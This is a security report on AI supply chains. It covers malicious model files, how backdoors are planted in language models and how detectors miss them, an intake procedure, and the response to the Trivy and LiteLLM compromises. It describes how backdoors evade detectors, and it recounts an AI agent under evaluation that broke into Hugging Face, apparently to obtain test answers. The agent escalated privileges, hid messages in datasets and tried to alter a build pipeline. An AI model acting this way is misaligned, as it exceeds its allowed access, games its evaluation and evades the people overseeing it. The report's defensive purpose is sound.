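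Nabeel and Starov used an AI agent to search TensorFlow's source code for functions that could read files, write them or send data to another machine. It found several, including some meant for printing or debugging. The researchers used these functions to build two demonstration models, one that stole a file and one that installed malware, and report that the scanners on the main hubs did not detect this kind of misuse. They propose a second scan in which a language model judges what each operation could do, which should catch more but will also make mistakes.

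Pickle scanners have similar gaps. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Liu and colleagues got disguised pickle code past current detection tools. Nguyen and colleagues also cite flaws in PickleScan, a widely used scanner, that let malicious PyTorch files through. A list of permitted functions is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because a legitimate model needs only a few functions and an attacker can choose from thousands. Refusing pickle files altogether is simpler, now that safetensors is widely available.

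### How a model learns a backdoor

None of these tools can find a model backdoor, because a backdoored model can consist entirely of ordinary numbers in a safe format. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a simple example. A small model learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. The attacker adds training examples that begin with "Quartz ledger:" and show the model agreeing with the user's suggestion, right or wrong. After training, the model agrees with false suggestions when the phrase appears and otherwise answers as accurately as before.

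An attacker can plant a backdoor by adapting a popular model and uploading the result. The alternative is data poisoning, in which the attacker puts examples that teach the backdoor where another developer will collect them as training data. The developer then builds the backdoor into the model without knowing it.

A backdoor matters more when the model can act as an agent, using software tools. *SilentCall* (2026) describes agents that make a hidden tool call when a cue appears. It reports that the user sees the same answer with or without the cue, so a tester who reads only the answers will notice nothing. Ordinary benchmarks don't help much either, since the backdoored models in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) lost less than 1% of their score on a standard test of conversation.

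The trigger can be ordinary text rather than an odd phrase. *SilentCall* summarises earlier work in which researchers built models that misbehaved when the prompt stated a certain year or contained news headlines from after the model's training. Such a model could pass every test on arrival and misbehave a year later. Further safety training may not remove the behaviour. Microsoft notes that several methods failed when Anthropic tried them on models it had deliberately backdoored.

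### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of a model's training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., October 2025) tested this assumption in a study by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per parameter, so the larger models were trained on far more clean data. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the data and trained every combination three times. Some extra runs on more or less data brought the total to 72 models.

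The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of a real document, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally otherwise. They measured this by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a clear success.

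| Model size (parameters) | Training data (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Approximate rise in perplexity after the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

The poisoned share of the data fell by a factor of more than 20 from the smallest model to the largest, and the attack still worked. With 100 poisoned documents, it failed at every model size. The number of poisoned documents therefore mattered much more than their share of the data.

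Gibberish is easy to teach a model and easy to notice. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code or ignoring safety rules, which earlier work found harder to install. The largest model in the experiment was small by current standards. The researchers tested the models straight after their main training, before the further training that turns a model into an assistant.

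Smaller experiments suggest that the pattern extends at least somewhat beyond gibberish. Souly and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a chat model from Meta, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The absolute number of poisoned examples again determined whether the attacks succeeded, and *SilentCall* reports the same for hidden tool calls. However, further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how Souly and colleagues had mixed in the poisoned examples.

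Anthropic also argues that the finding helps attackers less than it seems to, because the hard part is getting chosen text into a particular company's dataset and keeping its effect through later training. Writing 250 documents is easy by comparison, and an attacker who could be sure of getting one page into the training data could simply make it longer. This is a fair point about web pages, but it is less reassuring about fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, and a company may buy them from contractors, so a single dishonest supplier could easily provide enough poisoned examples.

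### How well detectors work

TrojAI, a research programme of the American intelligence agencies, funded work on backdoor detection from 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's weights without running the model, which is quick but works poorly on large models. Trigger inversion runs the model and searches for an input that sets off the backdoor. It was arguably more successful in the programme's later rounds, but it needs far more computing power.

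Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, searches for triggers in three steps:

1. It prompts the model with the special markers from its chat format. A backdoored model tends to respond with fragments of its training data, and poisoned examples appear especially often.
2. It picks out short pieces of text from these fragments that could be triggers.
3. It scores each candidate by its effect on the model. A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes the output much less random. Part of a trigger is often enough, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

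*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and the backdoors produced a fixed output. In a harder test with six models that wrote insecure code when triggered, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of them.

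Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still make no errors on 13 clean models about 5% of the time. Even a low false-alarm rate is a problem when backdoors are rare. Suppose a ministry scans 1,000 models, one of which has a backdoor, and the scanner wrongly flags 2% of clean models. It will raise about 20 false alarms and have an 88% chance of detecting the backdoored model, so any given alarm is probably false. The ministry needs staff who can investigate each alarm, for instance by testing the trigger the scanner suggests.

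The scanner also depends on the model leaking its trigger, and some backdoors leak very little. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this premise on a backdoor that responded to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, one was related to the backdoor. Microsoft says its scanner works best on fixed outputs and recommends it as one of several layers of defence. The scanner requires the model's weights, so customers who can only access a model through a provider's service cannot use it.

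Other recent detectors have the opposite weaknesses. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested a scanner on three backdoored and five clean models, and the scanner labelled clean ones "suspicious". Khilar's method looks for the word that the suspect model reacts to unusually strongly. It does this without running the model, by comparing its weights with those of the original model and of a few harmless adaptations of the original. In the Peru example it picked "ledger" out of a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. It found part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models.

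Khilar then attacked and defeated the method. In one attack, the training penalised the model for showing the sign that the detector looks for. The detector missed the trigger in all eight models trained this way, while the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy did not change. An attacker who knows which detector a ministry uses could do the same. Khilar also makes no claim about models much larger than a billion parameters.

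Theory suggests that no detector will ever catch every backdoor. Khilar cites cryptographic results showing that, for certain kinds of network, an attacker who sets the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no practical inspection will find. These results do not cover an attacker who can only poison training data, and there is an argument that backdoors planted that way can always be recovered in principle. This offers limited reassurance about models from outside, because whoever publishes a model controls its weights completely.

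An organisation that finds a backdoor may still be unable to remove it. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, though *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points to specialised training that reduced backdoors without knowledge of the trigger. Reese and colleagues also found that models can develop similar weaknesses accidentally when they learn false shortcuts from their data, so an alarm does not prove that somebody attacked the model. For most organisations, the sensible response to a confirmed trigger is to use a different model.

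### What hashes, signatures and hardware can prove

A matching hash shows that the bank has the publisher's file, but not how the publisher trained the model. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that because nobody can normally repeat the training exactly, the hash cannot confirm the publisher's claims about the data and program used.

Model signing proves who released the files. The publisher lists the hash of every file in the repository and signs the list, so a changed chat template is as easy to detect as changed weights. A signature made outside the hub still protects users if someone breaks into the hub, as has happened at Hugging Face. As with software releases, a dishonest or deceived publisher can sign something harmful.

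Attested hardware could reveal more about training. Some recent processors and GPUs can run a program in a protected area and issue a report of which program they loaded, signed with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. If a developer trained a model on such chips, the reports could link the hash of the weights to the hashes of the training program and the dataset. That would expose a publisher who trained on a different dataset from the one it claimed. The reports would not show whether the dataset was poisoned, and the buyer would have to trust the chip maker. Every machine in a large training run would also need to issue these reports.

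A buyer can already check some of the steps after training. Cesarano and Monperrus note that converting a model from one format to another normally gives identical results from identical inputs. Suppose the bank wants a compressed version of a well-known model that a stranger has uploaded. It can take the original developer's weights, run the same version of the compression tool with the same settings, and compare the resulting weights with the stranger's. If they match, the stranger added nothing to the weights. If the tool's output varies, the bank can use the version it made. The same approach works for a model made by merging an adapter into a base model. The check doesn't verify the original weights, but it reduces the number of people the bank has to trust.

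### An intake procedure

An organisation can combine these checks in a fixed order, so that no model reaches a machine with credentials before it has passed the earlier steps. For a model that the bank wants to use in its chatbot, the procedure could look like this:

1. Identify the source. Record who trained the model, what it is based on and who has changed it since. Prefer the original developer's release, follow the link from the developer's own website, and copy one exact commit to an internal mirror. Production systems should load models only from the mirror.
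2. Check the format. Accept weights only as safetensors. If the bank needs a model that exists only as a pickle file, convert it on a disposable machine with no credentials and no network connection. Keep trust_remote_code off, and treat any Python file or script in the repository as software that needs a review.
3. Verify the signature and hash every file. If the developer doesn't sign its models, compare the hashes with ones published somewhere other than the hub. Read the chat template, which is usually short enough to check by eye.
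4. Scan the files for malware and, where a suitable tool exists, the weights for backdoors. Investigate any alarm, but do not skip the remaining steps because a scan found nothing.
5. Load the model in isolation. Use a container that cannot reach the internet or any internal system, and record every attempt to open a connection, start a program or write a file. A safetensors model has no reason to do anything of the kind.
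6. Test its behaviour on the bank's own tasks. Connect it to dummy versions of its tools and log every call, including calls that leave no sign in the answer. Repeat some tests with different dates, names and languages.
7. Limit its permissions. Give the model only the tools and data that its task requires, and have ordinary software enforce the limits.

The sixth step can catch more than the benchmark results suggest. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, backdoors with triggers of two or three words went off by mistake on 0.1 to 0.3% of ordinary requests. A tester who logged the tool calls from 5,000 such requests could expect to find five to fifteen unexplained calls. A more precise trigger would produce fewer, and one that depends on a future date might produce none.

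The last step, limiting what the model can reach, matters most for a model that has passed all the others, because it does not depend on anyone finding the backdoor. If the bank's chatbot can read only the logged-in customer's account, a trigger phrase cannot make it reveal anyone else's. If its tools can send data only to the bank's own systems, a hidden call cannot send that data to an outside attacker. Similarly, a ministry that relies on a foreign open-weight model cannot inspect its training but can decide what the model can reach.

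Datasets need a shorter version of the same procedure. The bank should keep its own copy of what it downloaded, with hashes and the date, because the source may change. It should not assume the loading software has checked the files. Nguyen and colleagues point out that Hugging Face's Datasets library by default skips checksums, the hashes that would reveal a damaged or altered download.

Reading a sample is a weak defence against poisoning. If 250 of 10 million documents are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 1,000 at random has only about a 2.5% chance of seeing one. A computer search for rare phrases that recur in many unrelated documents has a better chance, because the poisoned documents have to share a trigger. The search will miss a trigger made of common words, or one that is a topic rather than a phrase. For fine-tuning data, the bank can also record which supplier provided each example,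 train small test models that each leave out one supplier's data, and see whether any suspicious behaviour disappears.

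## Running model hubs, gateways and AI clusters

A public model hub can't turn away untrusted data as a bank can, because its own machines process whatever strangers upload. Gateways and computing clusters have a milder form of this problem, since they handle many teams' work on shared machines that hold credentials for other systems. Operators of all three should assume that something malicious will eventually run, and limit which other systems it can reach.

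### A malicious dataset at Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent had entered part of the company's production systems. On 21 July, OpenAI identified the intruder as its own models, which it was evaluating at the time. Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July.

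The agent got in through the service that processes datasets, which uses a program called a worker to read each upload. It first tried to make the worker fetch data from an internal cloud address, but a list of permitted addresses blocked this, according to the security company Anzenna. The agent then uploaded a dataset that pointed to files on the worker's disk. The list covered only remote addresses, so the worker read the local files and returned them as ordinary dataset content. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the files included passwords, access tokens and some of the service's source code. The worker also treated a text field in the dataset's settings as an instruction, which let the agent run its own code.

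trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) points out that the agent rarely needed another software flaw from then on. Cloud providers give each machine an identity, which programs on that machine can request from an internal address called the metadata service. The agent requested this identity from inside the worker and used it to get credentials for a storage driver, a program that attaches disks to containers. The driver had permission to create containers anywhere in the cluster, and the agent used this permission to take full control of a machine.

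The main steps all happened on the evening of Saturday, 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| Time (UTC) | What the agent did | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| 19:53 | Created a container with full control of its machine, then spread to eleven machines | The storage driver had too many permissions, and no rule rejected such containers |
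| 21:23 | Connected a captured machine to the company's private network | A reusable network key was in the cluster's secret store |
| 22:43 | Became administrator of several clusters | The clusters shared one powerful credential |

The network key and the shared credential came from one stored object that held 136 keys. According to Anzenna, the agent gained control of two clusters within one second of using the shared credential. On Sunday it used other stolen credentials to reach internal source code. Its last recorded action was at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team cut its network access.

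### What the agent reached

The agent appears to have wanted the answers to a cybersecurity test. According to the timeline summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets that seem to contain such answers. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reported in a post-mortem that the agent extracted three partial datasets (cited in Help Net Security, *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions*, 2026). Both counts could be right, since the agent may have opened datasets it did not copy.

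The agent also used a fixed password from the worker's settings to read an internal database, and it read some records of searches on the dataset server. Network logs showed no sign of a large data transfer. Two attempts to reach the main production database failed because it accepted connections only from approved addresses. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and it verified that its container images and published packages were clean.

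The agent obtained write access to a small number of internal code repositories and proposed a change, apparently to make the build pipeline run it and reveal more credentials. Controls on what the pipeline could execute blocked the attempt. Without them, an intruder might have altered software that Hugging Face distributes, turning the breach into a supply chain attack on its users, including people who had never heard of the dataset service.

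Nearly all of this evidence comes from the victim. noze noted in July that no independent investigator had confirmed the timeline, and the Cloud Security Alliance compiled its post-mortem with Hugging Face's help. But the timeline is detailed enough for outsiders to check parts of it, and OpenAI's account agrees with its main points.

### Reading 17,000 events

Hugging Face had to work out from logs what the agent had done. It counted about 17,600 actions, including 4,914 on other systems before the agent reached Hugging Face. Many actions failed or repeated earlier ones. The agent had also split, compressed and disguised the data it sent, so an ordinary text search of the logs found only about a quarter of the exposed credentials.

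Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with leading AI models from commercial providers, including Claude Opus and Fable. The requests included real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked many of them because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face says the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

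Rob Lee of the training company SANS, who co-wrote the post-mortem, advises security teams to test such a model before they need it, and argues that an agreement with a provider to relax its safeguards is no substitute. This advice is sensible, and inexpensive for an organisation that already has GPUs. In the political argument over open-weight models, Nvidia cited the incident as evidence that defenders need models they can run themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open access could help attackers more than defenders in some cases. Whichever view is right, an operator can keep a working copy of a model that is already public.

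Lee reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images because fragments of the test's code looked just like real malware. An operator that expects to rebuild this way needs clean images that an intruder cannot alter, and enough practice to know how long a rebuild takes.

### What would have kept the breach small

Disposable workers would have interrupted the attack earliest. The operator starts a fresh, isolated worker for each upload, gives it that one file, and destroys it when the job ends. Both flaws in Hugging Face's dataset service would still have existed, but the worker's settings would have contained no passwords worth stealing, and the agent's code would have run briefly on a machine with access to nothing else. The worker can save its result using a permission that covers one output file and expires with the job. For files from strangers, a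 small virtual machine is safer than a container, because containers on a machine share its operating system kernel, and a flaw in the kernel can let code escape.

Two cluster settings would have helped even with the existing workers. Blocking the workers' access to the metadata service, as Hugging Face has since done, would have kept the agent from obtaining the machine's identity. A rule against containers with full control of their host would have stopped the step at 19:53. Storage drivers and similar programs sometimes need exceptions to that rule, so somebody has to review which accounts can create containers.

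The stolen secrets would have been less useful without standing credentials, which stay valid until somebody revokes them. The database password and the network key were both standing credentials, and the agent used the key to enrol machines in the private network 181 times. Tailscale, which supplies the network, admits that the key did not need to exist. It suggests alternatives, including a proxy that adds the credential to each request so that the program making the request never holds it.

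Short-lived credentials would not have been enough, because the agent could request new ones. The storage driver's credentials lasted only 24 hours, and the agent obtained them through a documented function. It also stole a signing key from the secret store and could use it to issue its own identity tokens. Encrypting the store on disk would not have helped, because the cluster decrypts a secret for any account with permission to read it. trackr.live recommends keeping signing keys in hardware or a cloud service that never releases them, behind a program that checks each request. Without that check, an intruder on the right machine could ask the service to sign anything.

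If each cluster had had its own credential, a stolen one would have given the agent control of only one cluster at 22:43, and it would have had to find another way into the next. The credentials also need separate storage, because they offer little protection if they are all in the same secret store, as the object with 136 keys shows.

Restricting outbound traffic would probably have helped less than it would at a bank. The agent sent commands and stolen data through public text-sharing and file-sharing sites. A list of permitted addresses would have blocked these sites, but a filter that blocks only addresses with a bad reputation would have let most of the traffic through. The agent also hid messages in datasets on Hugging Face itself, and used an application on the platform as a relay when a direct route was closed. A hub's workers have to exchange data with the hub, but they can do so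 through a narrow channel that accepts only the result of the current job.

The last failure was that nobody paged the on-call team. Hugging Face's detection system connected the warning signs but did not mark the alert as critical. The company hasn't said when the system made the connection, so the delay is hard to measure. The agent remained active for more than 39 hours after it became an administrator on Saturday night. If the container it created at 19:53 had triggered a page, an engineer would have had 2 hours and 50 minutes to act before the agent took over the other clusters. Hugging Face says a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

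Operators can't page someone for every odd event, so they have to choose which ones trigger alerts. Microsoft warns that a request to the metadata service looks routine, because AI containers often have good reasons to make one. Better candidates are events that should almost never happen, such as a dataset worker starting a command shell or one network key enrolling dozens of machines. The security company Elastic recommends alerting on outcomes like these, even for approved AI agents. Fake credentials also work well as decoys. No legitimate program should use one, so any attempt to do so justifies paging someone at any hour.

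For an operator with limited time, running workers without credentials removes the most risk because it does not depend on anyone noticing the attack. The two cluster settings and the weekend page take less effort but remove less risk.

### Why a gateway gathers keys

One purpose of an AI gateway is to keep provider keys out of other programs. Without a gateway, each of the bank's three applications would need its own copies of four provider keys, twelve copies in all. The gateway instead holds the four keys and gives each application a key that works only at the gateway. An attacker who breaks into one application gets no provider key, and the bank can cut that application off without affecting the others. Tailscale recommends a proxy with much the same design. However, a flaw in the gateway affects every application behind it.

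LiteLLM had such a flaw in April 2026, separate from the malicious releases of March and October. The gateway checks each caller's key against a database. According to its maintainers, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), the code put the caller's key directly into the text of the database query. A caller could therefore send database commands in place of a key, a technique called SQL injection. The flaw, CVE-2026-42208, scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity. The security company Sysdig saw attempts to exploit it about 36 hours after its disclosure, according to ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM* (2026).

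Requiring a valid key was no defence, because the flaw was in the code that checked the keys. A gateway that only the bank's own applications could reach would have been much safer than one open to the internet. Version 1.83.7 fixed the flaw by passing the caller's key to the database as data. Hive Pro, a security company, found no public reports of what attackers did afterwards, but advises treating any exposed gateway as compromised. That would mean replacing the gateway's provider keys as well as installing the update.

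Another LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-42271, let anyone with a valid key, even an ordinary user's, run commands on the gateway's server. The flaw was in a feature for testing connections to the tools that AI agents use. Many organisations give gateway keys to every developer, so one stolen laptop could have put all the provider keys at risk.

The bank could run a separate gateway for each application, with only the provider keys that application needs. This would limit the damage from a stolen server password or a careless administrator. It would help less against a flaw like CVE-2026-42208, because all the gateways would run the same code and an attacker could exploit each in turn. Spending limits on provider keys help in either case and take a few minutes to set.

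### Flaws that many clusters share

Much AI cluster software comes from research groups whose machines sat on a trusted network. Ray, a popular program for spreading AI work across many machines, accepts jobs over the network and for years had no login. Its developer, Anyscale, disputed that this was a vulnerability, arguing that operators should run Ray only inside a controlled network, but many operators did not. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been using exposed Ray clusters since at least September 2023 to mine cryptocurrency and steal credentials. Because of the dispute, some scanners did not warn about the problem.

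Anyscale had a point, since putting a cluster's controls on the open internet is unwise even with a login. But a network boundary protects only against attackers outside it. At Hugging Face, the agent was inside the network for about two and a half days, and an internal Ray cluster without a login would have run any job the agent submitted. Ray now offers a login token, which operators should turn on even for internal clusters.

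Nearly every cluster that runs AI work in containers on NVIDIA chips uses NVIDIA's container toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs. Part of the toolkit runs outside the container with full privileges. In July 2025 Wiz disclosed CVE-2025-23266, a flaw that let a malicious container built from a three-line file take control of its host machine. A rule against privileged containers would not have stopped this, because the malicious container did not need special privileges. On a machine that several customers share, one customer could have read the others' data and models.

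NVIDIA fixed that flaw, but operators should expect more. Its fix for an earlier container escape, CVE-2024-0132, was incomplete and needed another update. A cloud provider or national facility that rents GPUs to organisations that don't trust each other should give each one its own virtual machine or physical machines, rather than rely on containers to separate them.

Inference servers have shared flaws because their developers copied code from each other. Oligo found that Meta's Llama Stack accepted pickle data over a network connection, so anyone who could reach that connection could run code, just as a malicious model file can. Meta fixed the flaw in October 2024. Oligo later found nearly the same pattern in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max server. One SGLang file was labelled as adapted from vLLM.

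A bill of materials would not reveal copied code, because copied lines are not a package. Such copying also weakens a common plan for resilience, in which an operator runs two different inference servers so that a flaw in one leaves the other available. The operator should check whether the two servers share network-facing code, and should in any case let only the gateway and the other inference machines connect to them.

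### Ransomware built for model files

An intruder with control of a cluster can also destroy what is stored on it. On 1 July 2026, Sysdig first described an attacker it named Jadepuffer. Cloud Security Alliance's *JadePuffer* (2026) summarises the attack, in which an AI agent broke in through Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, then stole credentials and carried out destructive encryption. Sysdig's report of 20 July, *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026), describes the attacker returning to the same Langflow server with ransomware made for AI systems.

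The attacker got in through a flaw that let anyone run code on a Langflow server without logging in. The American government had listed the flaw as under active attack since May 2025, and version 1.3.0 fixes it. The attacker then found that the Langflow container could send commands to Docker, the program that manages containers on the host machine. That access amounts to full control of the host. When an attempt to download the ransomware failed, the attacker wrote and corrected a series of scripts to get out of the container, and had a working method in under six minutes.

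The ransomware looks for about 180 types of file, including model weights, training datasets and the indexes that AI applications search. The list includes safetensors files, which are safe to load but as easy to encrypt as any other file. The program cannot send data anywhere, so the attacker's only leverage is the victim's need to recover the files. Clark estimates that rebuilding a fine-tuned model costs $75,000 to $500,000.

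Some news coverage of the attack went beyond the evidence. Clark describes software designed to destroy models and an attempt to run it, but names no organisation that lost a model. Clark also mentions "planted" text that the agent read during the first attack, which suggests that Sysdig may have set up the server as a decoy. Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) disputes how autonomous the first attack was. Its analyst Aaron Walton thinks a human still directed the AI, and not very skilfully, since the attacker had kept no key to decrypt the victim's data.

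The defence is fairly ordinary, whoever was in charge. Langflow doesn't need access to Docker, and its account doesn't need permission to change model files. Clark's warning that an encrypted model often can't be restored applies only if no other copy exists. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes, which costs a few dollars a month to keep in cloud storage. The training data and the latest checkpoints (the saved states of an unfinished training run) take more space but also need copies. The copies should be in a separate account that the cluster's administrators can't delete from, because an intruder may become an administrator, as the agent did at Hugging Face.

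## Responding when a supplier has been compromised

An attacker who arrives through a supplier is more likely to copy credentials and leave everything working than to destroy files, which backups could restore. The victim may therefore learn of the attack only from a public notice. Even after the victim replaces the bad version with a good one, the attacker keeps whatever the malicious code has already copied.

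Sometimes the attacker also keeps a program running on the victim's machine. TeamPCP did this with Trivy, the scanner through which it reached LiteLLM in March 2026. *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), by Trivy's maker Aqua Security, reports that the malicious release installed a separate script on developers' own computers. The script kept checking an internet address for new programs to run. On 20 March the address led to a joke music video, but two days later it was serving working malware. A developer who had deleted Trivy in between would still have been running the script.

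### Did the bad version run?

Searching the software installed today can miss an attack, because a build server may have fetched the malicious version, run it once and wiped itself the same afternoon. The organisation needs to search its build logs and its mirror's download records for the whole period when the malicious version could have run. Aqua says it contained the attack at about 20:38 UTC on 19 March, but it tells users to suspect any run of trivy-action, the ready-made scanning step, until 05:40 the next morning. A search that stopped at the announced containment time would miss the last nine hours of that period.

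Version labels are also unreliable. The attackers moved trivy-action's existing tags to malicious commits, so a project's workflow file looked the same as before. They also copied the original authors, dates and descriptions onto those commits. The real scan still ran after the theft and produced its usual output. GitHub's logs record the hash of the commit each run downloaded, and the team should compare it with the published list of malicious commits.

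Even a pinned version needs checking. According to the official advisory, which GCVE reproduces, projects that had pinned trivy-action to a commit from before 9 April 2025 got a safe copy, but that copy could fetch a malicious version of a second tool, setup-trivy.

Searching the logs for runs of the malicious version can save a lot of work. StepSecurity checked 767 public repositories and confirmed malicious runs in 45, according to a summary on daily.dev. Five of those 45 had exposed credentials that the project itself had added, such as cloud keys. These counts come from one vendor and exclude private repositories. If the logs no longer exist, the team should assume that the malicious version ran.

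### From isolation to recovery

Once a team knows or suspects that the code ran, the order of its next steps matters:

1. Isolate the affected machines. Disconnect them from the network but leave them switched on if possible, because their memory may hold evidence. Stop every workflow that uses the tool. The day after the Trivy attack, the security and infrastructure teams behind Apache Software Foundation's *Trivy Security Incident* (2026) agreed to disable actions centrally, although only a few of the foundation's projects used Trivy.
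2. Preserve evidence before anyone cleans up. The FBI asks victims of TeamPCP to keep package names and versions, pipeline and network logs, a list of the exposed credentials, and any ransom messages. Store the copies where none of the exposed credentials can reach them.
3. List every credential the process could read, then every further credential that somebody could obtain with those.
4. Revoke all of them, and end any sessions that are already open, since a session can outlast the key that started it.
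5. Rebuild the machines from a known clean state. Researchers at the software company Sonatype, quoted in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*, suggest that this is often safer than trying to clean them.
6. Issue new credentials, and put them only on the rebuilt machines.
7. Watch for later use of the old credentials, and for accounts or keys that nobody remembers creating.

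The list of credentials should include everything the process had permission to read, even if no researcher has yet seen the malware take it, because early analyses are often incomplete. The Trivy malware searched more than 50 kinds of location for credentials. On GitHub's own build machines, it also read the memory of the program that runs the jobs, which exposed secrets that GitHub blanks out in its logs.

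Finding no traces of an attack is weak evidence that a machine was not compromised. Aqua recommends searching the victim's GitHub account for a repository called tpcp-docs, where the Trivy malware could publish stolen data, but the malware tried this only if its main method of sending the data out failed. SentinelLABS's *PCPJack* describes a different worm that deletes TeamPCP's files from the machines it infects and then steals the credentials again, so a machine with no sign of TeamPCP may have been compromised by both.

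### Aqua's incomplete rotation

Credential rotation means revoking credentials that may have been stolen and issuing new ones. Aqua had done this once before the March attack. In late February, attackers exploited a badly configured part of Trivy's build system and took a privileged token. The Trivy team disclosed the intrusion on 1 March and began replacing credentials.

The work took a few days, and the team did not revoke all the old credentials at the same time. Aqua later said, in a statement quoted by Help Net Security, that the attackers could have used a still-valid token to copy the new secrets as they appeared. On 19 March the attackers returned and published the malicious releases.

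Aqua does not say it has proof of the copying. It also says the rotation missed some credentials, which would have been enough by itself. A team can make either mistake without noticing, because everything works normally afterwards.

The next attempt at containment also failed. On 22 March the attacker published two more malicious container images and, about six hours later, made some of Aqua Security's internal repositories public. Aqua concluded that the attacker had regained access. It then revoked tokens and locked down automated accounts across its whole open-source organisation. The company reports no sign of damage to its commercial products, which it builds on a separate system with no shared secrets.

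### Replacing credentials one at a time or all at once

Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* recommends revoking every credential before issuing any replacement, although this causes downtime. The container company's public registry had carried some of the malicious images.

Suppose a malicious scanner has run in the bank's build pipeline and copied the pipeline's three credentials, which give access to the source code, the container images and the production cluster. Anyone with the source code credential can change a workflow to make it print whatever the pipeline holds. An engineer needs an hour to issue and test each replacement credential. The bank does not have to rebuild the build machines because they are temporary.

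| Time | One at a time | Everything first |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Issue a new cluster credential while the old one still works | Stop the pipeline and revoke all three |
| 10:00 | Revoke the old cluster credential, issue a new image credential | New cluster credential ready |
| 11:00 | Revoke the old image credential, issue a new source code credential | New image credential ready |
| 12:00 | Revoke the old source code credential | New source code credential ready, restart the pipeline |
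| **New credentials the attacker could have copied** | **3** | **0** |
| **Time without releases** | **none** | **3 hours** |

With the gradual method, the attacker's old source code credential works until noon. By then, all three replacements have been in the pipeline for at least an hour, so the bank has exposed them to the attacker.

Three hours without releases does little harm, because the chatbot keeps answering customers. The disruption is greater if the attacker may have used the cluster credential to get into the applications and the gateway. The bank then has to revoke their ten credentials as well, and parts of the service stay down until the new ones work. At 15 minutes each, one engineer needs two and a half hours to replace them.

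The bank could shorten the interruption by revoking the source code credential first and replacing the others gradually. That works only if the bank has correctly identified every credential that can be used to read another, and few organisations should rely on that during an attack. An organisation whose service cannot stop, such as a hospital, could instead prepare a clean copy of the system under a separate administrator account, with credentials that nobody in the old system can read. It can then switch to the copy and revoke all the old credentials at once. The attacker may still have access to the old system while the organisation prepares the copy.

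### What followed the March campaign

Victims of TeamPCP kept coming to light for months. Martin names the European Commission and GitHub among the organisations hit through other people's software. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), TeamPCP claimed in May to have compromised at least 3,800 of GitHub's repositories after a GitHub developer installed a tampered code extension. SC Media's *Google had undercover analyst inside TeamPCP hacking group* reports that OpenAI and Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models, were also affected.

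In August, CloudSEK counted roughly 2,500 organisations exposed through LiteLLM, including Nvidia, Samsung and Cisco. It stressed that exposure did not prove anyone had broken into them, according to ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever*. Counting every exposed organisation probably explains why CloudSEK's total is higher than the police estimate for the whole campaign. The police estimate may still grow, since officers seized about 100 terabytes of data from one address and expect to find more victims in it, according to ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026), an unofficial transcript of the press conference.

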